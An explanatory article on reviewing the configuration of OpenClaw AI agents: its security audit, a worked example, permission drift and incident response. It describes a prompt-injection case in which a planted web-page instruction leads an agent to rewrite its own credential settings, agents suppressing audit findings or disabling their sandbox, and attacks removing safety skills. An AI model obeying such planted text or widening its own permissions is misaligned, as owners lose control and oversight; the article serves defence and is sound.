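A *configuration review* is a systematic check of an agent's settings, tools and credentials for powers or exposure that nobody intended. It examines what the agent can actually do, which can differ from what the owner wants to allow, as set out in a security profile. This can happen because one setting overrides another, a protective option never took effect, or the owner forgot about someone with access.

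### The steps of a review

Suppose an owner runs an OpenClaw agent that answers questions in a street's WhatsApp group, such as when the council collects the recycling. A review of this agent has five steps:

1. *List the people, tools, credentials and network openings.* If the group is open, everyone in it belongs on the list, along with anyone the owner has approved through a pairing code. OpenClaw stores those approvals outside the main configuration file, so an owner who reads only that file can miss them. Network openings include remote access to the Gateway and *webhooks*, which are addresses where other services can send messages that start the agent.
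2. *Work out what each person can cause the agent to do.* The owner follows every path from a person's message through the tool policy, the sandbox and the credentials. If the agent has an unrestricted shell, a neighbor who has only ever asked about recycling could also have it delete the owner's photos.
3. *Compare the result with the intended use.* This agent needs to read one document and reply in one group. Anything else it can do is an excessive permission.
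4. *Fix the differences.* It usually makes sense to start with who can reach the agent, because changing one setting can shut out many people at once. Tools and credentials come next.
5. *Check again.* The owner can ask from a neighbor's phone for something the agent should no longer be able to do. A refusal isn't enough, because the model may have declined a request that its tools still allow, so the owner should also look at the list of tools.

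Software can do much of the listing and some of the second step, but it can't do the third without information about what the owner wants to use the agent for.

### OpenClaw's built-in audit

The `openclaw security audit` command reviews an OpenClaw installation. By default, it only reads the configuration and the file system, without changing anything or loading the installed plugins. It checks who can message the agent and which tools they can reach, how the Gateway accepts connections, and whether other accounts on the computer can open the agent's files. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running the command after any configuration change and before opening the agent to a network.

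Each problem the audit reports is a *finding* with a fixed identifier. For example, `gateway.bind_no_auth` names the area and then the fault, which is that the Gateway accepts remote connections without a token or password. Each finding is graded as information, warning or critical. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists about 120 kinds of finding, why each one matters and which setting to change. Some kinds have two possible grades, and the choice can depend on other settings, such as whether the Gateway is open to remote connections.

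With `--deep`, the audit tries to connect to the running Gateway, runs any checks that plugins supply for themselves, and searches plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns. Connecting can reveal problems that the configuration file doesn't show, but the attempt can fail. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists a failed connection as a low-severity threat because an owner might mistake it for a clean result. OpenClaw's current audit reports the failure as a separate warning.

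The `--fix` option repairs little. The catalog marks 15 kinds of finding as automatically repairable, and all of them concern file permissions. The option also changes most open group chats to an allow list. It does not replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change network settings, or remove plugins and skills. This caution is reasonable, because closing a private file to other accounts rarely breaks anything, while software can't determine whether an owner needs the shell or remote access.

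### Checks that join two settings

Some of the most serious findings come from combining who can reach the agent with what it can do for them. Their identifiers begin with `security.exposure`:

| Who can reach the agent | What they can reach through it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People in shared or public chats | Shell commands | Warning, or critical if any agent can run every command |
| Anyone, through open direct messages or groups | Elevated mode, which runs commands outside the sandbox | Critical |
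| Anyone, through open direct messages or groups | Shell or file tools without sandbox or workspace limits | Critical or warning |
| Anyone, through open direct messages or groups | Tools for updates, scheduled jobs or plugins | Critical |

If an agent in an open group has no tools, strangers can talk to it and run up the owner's model bill. By default, OpenClaw gives one trusted owner an unrestricted shell, and the developers describe the finding for this setting as a "broad posture warning, not proof of a bug". When an agent has both settings, a stranger can run any command on the owner's computer, so the combination gets a higher grade than either setting alone.

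A single setting can also warrant a critical rating. OpenClaw rates an open direct-message policy as critical even if the agent has few tools.

Other checks use one setting to interpret another. When several agents on one Gateway can read each other's conversations, the audit normally reports this as information only, since the agents may all serve one person. It raises this to a warning if the owner has sandboxed an agent, restricted its tools or opened it to other people. Those choices suggest that the owner trusts some agents less than others, so shared conversations are more likely to be a mistake.

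The audit also checks the model's size against the tools it can use. It can report a critical finding when a model with up to 300 billion parameters has web or browser tools and no sandbox. According to OpenClaw, smaller models are more likely to follow instructions planted in the pages they read.

### Settings that look protective but do nothing

An owner may write a restriction, see no error message and assume that it works. The audit checks for several restrictions that have no effect:

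- *Sandbox options with the sandbox off.* An owner can give the sandbox a strict network rule and leave its main switch off. Commands then run on the host computer, where the rule doesn't apply.
- *Deny entries that match nothing.* OpenClaw can run commands on paired devices, such as a Mac, and has a separate deny list for them. The list recognizes only exact names such as `system.run`. An entry such as `rm`, meant to stop files from being deleted, matches nothing because `rm` is part of the text that `system.run` carries out.
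- *Restrictions that another setting defeats.* The audit flags two combinations described earlier: a strict global profile that one agent overrides, and denied file tools alongside a shell that no sandbox limits.

Some ineffective settings make the agent less useful without making it more dangerous. If an owner sets OpenClaw to run commands in the sandbox but leaves the sandbox off, OpenClaw does not run them. An allow list that identifies people by changeable display names admits nobody if name matching is off. Owners soon notice these mistakes because something stops working. They are much less likely to notice an ineffective restriction because the agent still does everything they ask, so checks that find such restrictions are especially useful.

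### A worked review

Here is an invented configuration for the street's agent:

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    tailscale: { mode: "funnel" },
    auth: { mode: "password", password: "maple-street-9" },
  },
  tools: { profile: "minimal", exec: { security: "full", ask: "off" } },
  agents: {
    defaults: { sandbox: { mode: "off", docker: { network: "none" } } },
    entries: { street: { tools: { profile: "coding" } } },
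  },
  channels: { whatsapp: { dmPolicy: "pairing", groupPolicy: "open" } },
}
```

The file contains four faults. Anyone in the WhatsApp group can use the agent. The agent's "coding" profile, which includes the shell, replaces the "minimal" one. The sandbox has a network rule but is turned off. The owner also set up remote access through Tailscale's Funnel option, which exposes the Gateway to the whole internet, and protected it with a 14-character password.

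Two more faults are not in the text of the file. Every account on the computer can read the file, and the owner has installed a weather plugin without setting a list of permitted plugins. The `exec` settings only repeat OpenClaw's defaults.

OpenClaw's documented order of repair has six levels:

1. Open chats combined with tools
2. Public network exposure
3. Remote browser control
4. File permissions
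5. Plugins
6. The choice of model

Within the first level, owners should restrict who can reach the agent before they tighten its tools and sandbox. Going by the catalog, the audit should report at least these findings:

| Level | Finding | Grade | After `--fix` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec`: the open group can reach the shell | Critical | Should disappear |
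| 1 | `tools.profile_minimal_overridden`: one agent replaces the strict profile | Warning | Remains |
| 1 | `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`: the sandbox rule has no effect | Warning | Remains |
| 2 | `gateway.tailscale_funnel`: the Gateway is on the public internet | Critical | Remains |
| 2 | `gateway.password_too_short`: the password has fewer than 24 characters | Warning | Remains |
| 4 | `fs.config.perms_world_readable`: other accounts can read the configuration | Critical | Disappears |
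| 5 | `plugins.extensions_no_allowlist`: no list limits which plugins load | Warning | Remains |

It would probably report others too. For example, it has separate findings for the unrestricted shell and for a password written directly in the configuration file.

The readable file is graded critical but comes fourth in the order, after several warnings. This makes sense for a computer that only the owner uses, because no one else has an account from which to read it. On a shared family computer, the owner might reasonably fix it sooner.

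#### What the automatic repair leaves behind

Only two of the seven findings should disappear after `--fix`. The catalog marks the group finding as not automatically repairable, but the repair turns the open group into an allow list and so removes half of the combination. On WhatsApp, it can also fill the new list with people the owner has already approved for direct messages. Suppose one neighbor is among them:

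| Person | Intended | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most group members | Ask about recycling | Run any command | Nothing |
| The approved neighbor | Ask about recycling | Run any command | Run any command |
| Strangers on the internet | Nothing | Try to guess the password | Try to guess the password |
| Other accounts on the computer | Nothing | Read the password | Use the password if they have already read it |

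The repair has shut out most of the people the agent was meant to serve, while the approved neighbor can still run commands on the owner's computer. OpenClaw may warn that several people seem to share the agent. But it treats approved senders as trusted by the owner, so the most serious finding can disappear even though the neighbor still has this access.

The owner has to make the remaining changes by hand. Removing the "coding" profile takes away the shell, and the owner can then allow only the `read` tool, inside a working sandbox that contains the recycling document. Tailscale's Serve option would keep remote access within the owner's private network. The owner should replace the password, because other people may already have seen it, and remove the weather plugin, which this agent doesn't need.

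Once the agent can only read that document, the owner could reopen the group at much lower risk. A second audit should confirm that the settings have changed, and a test message from a neighbor should show that the agent still answers questions about recycling.

### False alarms

A finding isn't always a fault. An owner may have good reasons for an unrestricted shell, and an automated check can't weigh those reasons.

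Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* how many findings can depend on such judgments. They scanned OpenClaw with their own tool, Agent Audit, which searches a program's code for risky patterns instead of reading one owner's settings. The scan produced 680 raw findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives.

Most of the 615 concerned the broad privileges of OpenClaw's extensions. A general security rule flags such broad access, but OpenClaw grants it on purpose and tells operators to install only code they trust. The privileges the tool found were real, but they counted as false positives because they matched OpenClaw's stated policy. Someone who rejects that policy might count many of them as real problems.

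Of the other 65 findings, the researchers list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. Fifty-eight of the 65 concerned exposed credentials, including direct access to a Mac's password store. The other seven concerned code execution, including a community skill that downloaded a script and ran it immediately.

The 90.4% false alarm rate applies to the general-purpose scanner, not to OpenClaw's own audit, which is a different program that examines different material. Even for that scan, the figure is only a rough estimate, because the scanner sorted its own findings automatically. It still suggests that an owner who runs a general-purpose scanner on an agent should expect a long list of findings, most of which may describe features the developers intended. People may then stop reading the findings carefully, as they do with approval prompts.

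### What an audit can miss

Eykholt and colleagues point out that a valid configuration can still fail to express what its owner wanted. An owner who misunderstands how OpenClaw's layered rules override one another can write a valid policy that passes an audit but does not do what they intended. For example, an owner who allows the `message` tool, intending it only for replies, may overlook its wider default reach. The researchers base this argument on their analysis of OpenClaw's design and did not measure how often such errors occur.

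A clean audit doesn't prove that an agent follows least privilege. OpenClaw presents the audit partly as a check for drift from its defaults, and those defaults let a trusted owner's agent run any command without an approval prompt. The audit's catalog of checks isn't exhaustive, but it lists none for the scopes of a connected Google account. An agent that only needs to read mail could therefore pass with a token that also lets it send and delete messages.

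#### Scan limits and suppressed findings

The deep scan checks up to 500 source files per plugin or skill, starting with a plugin's declared entry points, and skips files larger than 1 MiB. It also stops after 100,000 directory entries. When it reaches a limit, it reports that the scan was incomplete, and the owner has to inspect the rest another way. Even a complete scan only looks for suspicious patterns, so it can't show that a plugin is safe.

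Owners can also *suppress* a finding they have decided to accept, which removes it from the main list. This keeps permanent warnings about intentional settings from obscuring new ones. But an owner may suppress a warning for a good reason and forget to restore it once the reason no longer applies. OpenClaw reduces this risk by always showing a notice when suppressions are active and by keeping the hidden findings in the audit's machine-readable output. It also reports a separate finding for each setting that turns off a protection, so suppressing one does not hide the others.

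An agent with a shell may be able to suppress findings about itself. OpenClaw normally requires approval before an agent's shell command can add or remove a suppression, but not when commands run with full access and no prompts, which is the default on the host computer. In that setup, the notice about active suppressions may be the owner's only sign of the change.

### Daily inspection with ClawKeeper

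An owner also has to remember to run an audit. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for OpenClaw that can schedule its own inspections. One part is a skill that has the agent check its computer daily for unusual processes, wide-ranging outside connections, unauthorized folder changes and differences from a saved configuration. It can also summarize recent conversations and flag risky requests, such as attempts to obtain a login key.

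A separate plugin checks the configuration and scores it out of 100. In the researchers' example, an installation scored 83. One finding was that a Gateway was set to accept local connections without naming the exact local address. The report included commands for the owner to fix this and rerun the audit. The plugin also stores digital fingerprints of important files to detect later changes.

Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attack cases, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people judged whether it had blocked each threat without interfering with legitimate work. It succeeded in 85% to 90% of cases in every category, while the best competing tool in each category succeeded in 45% to 70%.

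These results provide little evidence about configuration review. Only one category dealt mainly with existing misconfigurations, such as a Gateway open to every network without authentication. ClawKeeper succeeded in 17 of those 20 cases (85%), compared with 65% for the best competitor. The researchers built the test themselves and reported no results for OpenClaw without added protection. They gave an example of the daily inspection but did not measure how many faults it finds or how often it raises false alarms.

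The researchers acknowledge that if an agent inspects itself, an attacker could end the inspections by telling it to remove its safety skills. They propose a second OpenClaw agent, called the Watcher, that monitors the first from outside. The Watcher is harder to disable, but running both agents on one computer takes about as much computing power as two OpenClaw installations. Running the Watcher on a remote server avoids that load but sends the owner's session data there.

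### Help for non-technical owners

Many owners would struggle to interpret an identifier such as `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, wrote a guide for them, with seven main recommendations:

- Run the agent under a standard computer account, never an administrator's.
- Install plugins and skills only from OpenClaw's official store, and scan them first.
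- Turn on the sandbox.
- Back up important files, and require confirmation before risky actions.
- Keep passwords and keys out of chats.
- Pay for the model with prepaid credit, so that a runaway task can't produce an unlimited bill.
- Back up the configuration before each update, and read the release notes.

Most of the guide's advice is sound and easy to follow, but its advice on sandboxing needs care. The guide also states that recent versions automatically run unconfigured commands in a sandbox if one is available. According to OpenClaw, however, sandboxing is optional, and commands run on the host computer while it is off. Owners should therefore check that it is on.

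The researchers also built a skill called Aegis4All. When the owner types "safe check", it runs OpenClaw's audit, adds checks for things like billing and backups, and calculates a score out of 100. Other commands add safety rules to the agent's instructions and show repair guides. After repairs, the score rose from 58 to 76 on the researchers' Linux test machine and from 62.5 to 76.5 on their Windows machine. On both machines, they put off creating a separate computer account, the first recommendation in their guide, because moving the agent to a new account would have stopped the Gateway.

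A higher score doesn't always mean a safer agent. Both machines failed the check on direct messages because their configurations didn't specify a policy for them, but most chat services already default to `pairing`. Setting `pairing` explicitly on the Linux machine helped raise its score but may not have changed how the agent behaved. The failed check looks like a false positive, though the researchers report none.

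Ten people without a technical background then tried Aegis4All. All ten ran the scan by themselves and made at least one repair, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six completed every repair, all of them among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the repair guides. The other three found the guides confusing. This is only suggestive in such a small group, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that people had more trouble understanding the instructions than running the tool.

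The participants became more confident that they could check an agent and verify a repair. Their confidence in configuring an agent also rose, from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, but it was still the lowest of the eight items measured. An owner who can run an audit may therefore need help acting on the results.

### Whether reviews reduce incidents

None of this work compares incident rates between owners who review their agents and owners who don't. Zheng and colleagues measured settings, knowledge and ease of use, and left controlled and long-term studies to future work. Liu and colleagues measured how well their system handled attacks they had prepared. Researchers could test the effect of reviews directly by reminding a randomly chosen half of a group of owners to run an audit, then counting exposures and harmful actions in both halves over several months. The group would have to be large because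 serious incidents are probably rare for any one owner.

The audit probably still helps somewhat, because it checks for open network settings, weak passwords and missing authentication, which helped expose agents in early 2026. Correcting one of these problems closes that way in. But OpenClaw already had the audit in February 2026, when scanners were finding tens of thousands of reachable agents. Many owners had presumably never run it or had ignored its findings.

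A review might also have prevented the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, but probably only if she had done part of it by hand. The audit might have given only a general warning about unrestricted commands, but in the third step of a manual review she would have seen that her agent's credential allowed more than its task required.

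## How permissions widen again after a review

A configuration review describes an agent as it is that day. Afterwards, the owner approves commands, installs add-ons and updates the software, and any of these can give the agent a power that the review didn't cover. *Permission drift* is this gradual widening of an agent's effective authority after its last review. Salomon and colleagues point out that the exposure lasts until someone changes the agent's setup, even if the agent rarely uses the extra power.

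### Where the extra permissions come from

When an approval prompt offers "always allow", one click approves the current request and every later one like it. Each interruption gives owners a reason to click it, but little prompts them to cancel it later. What the click permits depends on how the software matches later requests. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* describe reusable permissions that can be limited to the exact arguments and working folder the owner approved. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also checks that the script's contents haven't changed. The script may still behave differently if it loads other code that has changed.

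Plugins and skills can change after the owner has checked them. Unless the owner pins a plugin's version, an update can add code the owner has never reviewed. OpenClaw also has an option that automatically trusts the programs skills use, so installing a skill may let the agent run more commands without asking for approval.

Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco report that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. The figure shows that adding skills is risky, but it doesn't measure how many skills have permissions they don't need or how long owners keep them.

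#### Updates that change a default

An update can widen an agent's permissions without changing the owner's configuration file. If the file omits a setting, the agent uses the default, which developers can change. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* describes two such changes. Default session visibility expanded from one agent's conversations to those of every agent on the Gateway, and contact between agents went from off to on by default. Owners' explicit restrictions stayed in force.

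OpenClaw's developers added and enforced the visibility setting to fix a security flaw. According to an advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.14 could expose one person's transcripts to another on a shared agent. The advisory describes the risk as generally low for most owners, who run a single agent or trust everyone involved.

The September change suits those owners too, because their agents can now cooperate without setup. It is a poor default for someone who runs a private agent alongside one for visitors. A warning about the change appears near the top of the release notes, but the notes cover more than 1,200 code changes, and many owners probably never open them.

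Deleting an agent can widen access for the remaining agents. In OpenClaw, an owner can list which agents may contact each other. If the deletion leaves that list empty, OpenClaw allows every pair of agents to contact each other.

#### Forgotten jobs and exceptions

OpenClaw lets an agent create scheduled jobs that continue after the original conversation ends. If an owner asks for a check of flight prices every morning before a holiday, the agent will keep browsing the web every morning after the holiday unless someone cancels the job. OpenClaw now denies tools to scheduled jobs once their creator's account is gone, but this doesn't help if the creator still has an account and has forgotten the job.

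Owners also turn off protections to find out why something isn't working, then forget to turn them back on. For example, OpenClaw has a debugging setting that relaxes its handling of untrusted content from Gmail. Its July 2026 guide advises using this setting only temporarily, with an isolated agent that has few tools. The audit reports known dangerous debugging settings, but it can't determine whether the owner still needs them.

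#### Credentials that outlive their purpose

Deleting a connector from an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the connector's token, and replacing a credential can leave the old one behind. For example, if an owner pastes a new key into OpenClaw's setup chat, the previous key stays in the secret store until someone removes it.

In early 2026, even an owner who replaced one of OpenClaw's own tokens after it was stolen could leave an intruder with access. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* (2026) describes a flaw that left existing connections open after the owner replaced a device's token. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records the same problem with the Gateway's shared token. It also records a case in which a running Gateway could accept the old token until it restarted.

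### When an agent changes its own settings

An agent can also widen its own permissions. OpenClaw's `gateway` tool once let the model edit the configuration through two operations, `config.patch` and `config.apply`. This was convenient for small requests, such as telling the agent to answer in a group only when someone mentioned it. But the same configuration controlled the sandbox, the network and the rules for shell commands, so the developers added a guard that refused changes to any setting on a protected list.

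The developers maintained this list by hand, and it didn't keep up as the configuration grew. The guard allowed changes to anything the list omitted, so the model could change sensitive settings that nobody had thought to add.

OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the guard had failed to protect settings for the sandbox, plugins, Gateway authentication and connections to MCP servers, among others. The first repair, in version 2026.4.20, added these to the protected settings. It also covered attempts to get around the guard by changing a setting for one agent instead of all of them, or by changing a single entry within a list.

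The longer list still had gaps. A second advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr), lists settings that the model could still change, including some that affected shell commands, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of protected settings with a list of the few settings the model could change, which were for prompts, models and group mentions. The guard rejected changes to any others. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because new settings stay protected unless the developers open them to the model. Like Hardy's compiler, the original guard may have been adequate when its programmers wrote it but become unsafe as the system around it changed.

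#### Why the flaw was rated high

GitLab gives the second flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, even though the `gateway` tool was restricted to the owner. That restriction determined only whose conversations included the tool, and the model wrote the tool calls in those conversations.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarize a web page that contains a planted instruction to change where OpenClaw forwards credentials. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the `gateway` tool from the owner's session. The guard finds no matching entry on its list, so the Gateway saves the change. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, and the new setting remains after the agent restarts.

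OSV bases the high rating on OpenClaw's security model, which does not treat the AI model as trusted. The guard was supposed to separate the AI model's authority from the operator's, but it failed. The earlier advisory rated a very similar flaw medium, at 6.0, and noted that an outsider could not use it to take over the Gateway without logging in. The two scores use different versions of the scale and different assumptions about the attack, so they don't show how much worse the second flaw was.

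If the owner and the model are separate parties, a tool call from the owner's session shows that the owner started the session, but not that the owner consented to the call. This matters even without an attacker. An agent whose sandbox prevents it from completing a task might turn the sandbox off, which would be overreach with lasting effects.

The repair closed only one path to the configuration. An agent with an unrestricted shell could still edit the file directly, so the repair helped most when the owner had already denied the agent shell access or confined the shell to a sandbox.

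#### How the rules loosened again

OpenClaw later moved these changes to the `openclaw` tool, which passes the agent's request to a separate setup agent. That agent works through fixed operations, such as changing a named setting or installing a plugin. The rules for approving its changes have also shifted:

| Version or date in 2026 | Rule for a configuration change requested by an agent |
|---|---|
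| Before 2026.4.20 | Allowed unless the setting was on the protected list |
| 2026.4.20 | The same, with a longer list |
| 2026.4.23 | Refused unless the setting was on a short permitted list |
| Late August, through `openclaw` | A person had to approve each change |
| From 2026.9.2, through `openclaw` | Permitted changes apply automatically with full access; otherwise a person must approve them |

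In late August, OpenClaw required the person to approve these changes in the operator's interface, and replying "yes" in the chat did not count. The September release notes describe the approval step as redundant for sessions with full access. This is reasonable if the agent can already run any command, since it could make the same change through the shell. But a saved change lasts beyond the session, and an approval prompt gives the owner a chance to notice it.

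OpenClaw still requires a person to approve any expansion of the agent's standing permission to make such changes. For example, an agent can't remove the setting that keeps its changes under human review without that approval. This preserves part of the separation between owner and model, although an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to get around the requirement.

### What limits drift

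Several controls can end extra permissions or make them easier to find. None covers every cause of drift.

*Expiry dates* remove permissions that the owner has forgotten. Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has listed standing permissions for recurring jobs, with the exact command and the number of times the agent has used each one. If an owner cancels a permission, the job must request approval again the next time it runs. On centrally managed installations, administrators can also set how long new permissions last. Owners can use the counts to find unused permissions they could remove and to measure drift on their own agents.

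Short expiry periods produce more prompts, which can contribute to approval fatigue, so it makes sense to use them for permissions that could do serious damage and allow longer periods for harmless ones. Salomon and colleagues recommend that organizations record who is responsible for each exception they accept, when to review it and when it expires. Their paper doesn't measure how often agents keep permissions they no longer need.

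*Pinned versions* keep a plugin at the exact version the owner checked. The audit warns about plugins that aren't pinned and installed versions that differ from the recorded ones. It also warns when OpenClaw has no integrity data, such as a checksum, to verify a plugin's files against. However, a pinned plugin won't receive security fixes until the owner chooses a newer version, so someone still has to look for updates.

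*Comparison with a saved state* can catch changes between reviews. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* describes how an operator writes rules for the installation, checks that the installation meets them, and saves a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the rules, the observed settings and the result. The `policy watch` command then repeats the check every two seconds and reports any mismatch. Another command compares the rules themselves with a baseline, which can show whether someone has loosened them.

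These tools detect drift but don't stop the agent from using its new permissions. According to OpenClaw, the policy check also leaves out individual agents' credential stores. If an owner replaced a read-only token there with one that could send mail, the check might still find a match with the saved state.

#### Logs that identify a person and a permission

After an unwanted action, the owner needs to know who started the task, what the agent did and which permission allowed it. For a scheduled message, a useful log would record the job, who created it, the exact command and who approved that command. If the log shows only the message and the time, the owner can't tell whether a housemate misused the agent or an old job kept running.

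Recent versions of OpenClaw record more of this information, including the signed-in user behind a run and the outcome of approval requests. But everyone who uses the Gateway's shared password appears in the log as the same owner, so each person needs a separate login to be identifiable.

OpenClaw also keeps a history of configuration changes, including edits made by hand while the Gateway was off. The history records which settings changed but not their values, so an owner may need a backup to find a setting's earlier value. Role changes can be missing, because OpenClaw applies them even if it fails to record them.

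#### Reviews after particular events

Much drift begins with an event that the owner can recognize, which makes it a good time for another review:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Software update | Defaults for settings that the configuration omits |
| New or updated plugin, skill or connector | New tools, credentials and commands that need no approval |
| Someone leaves or loses a device | Approved senders, roles, shared passwords, tokens and scheduled jobs |
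| Deletion of an agent | Contact lists that may now be empty |
| End of a debugging session | Protections that are still off |
| Configuration change by the agent | Whether the owner wanted it |

"Always allow" choices build up without any such event, so owners should also review them every few months. Owners can prevent some surprises from updates by writing important restrictions into the configuration, even when they match the current default. Owners who had done this kept their restrictions when session visibility changed in September.

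### Withdrawing access after misuse

When someone has misused an agent, the order of the response matters. If the owner replaces a password while the agent is still running, for example, the agent may be able to read the new one. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* starts with containment, followed by replacing credentials, investigating and collecting evidence. In practice, it is safer to save the evidence early:

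1. *Stop the agent.* The owner should shut down the Gateway and check for commands that are still running. Switching to a stricter permission mode isn't enough, because it doesn't undo completed actions or commands that have already started.
2. *Close the ways in.* This means turning off remote access, disabling risky direct messages, and removing any asterisk that lets everyone instruct the agent. The owner should also remove the person responsible from the approved senders and roles.
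3. *Save the evidence.* The owner should copy the logs, conversation transcripts and configuration. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder, which some computers empty when they restart.
4. *Replace the Gateway's credentials.* The owner needs a new token or password, and then has to update every device that should still connect. Doing this while the Gateway is off also avoids the problem of old connections staying open.
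5. *Cancel credentials at outside services.* These include tokens for mail and chat services and keys for model providers. Email is often the most urgent, because other services send password resets there.
6. *Look for changes that could restore access.* Someone who misused the agent may have left behind a scheduled job, a plugin, a new approved sender or a looser setting.
7. *Test before returning to normal use.* The owner should run the deep audit and confirm that the old credentials no longer work.

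The owner has to cancel tokens for outside services at the services that issued them. If a former flatmate has copied the agent's Gmail token, shutting down the Gateway or deleting the token from OpenClaw won't affect that copy. The flatmate may still be able to read the owner's mail from another computer until Google stops accepting the token.

If the operator misused the agent, other people may be unable to carry out the first four steps, because the operator controls the Gateway. An employer or another account holder should then start with the outside services, where they can cancel the agent's access without the operator's help.
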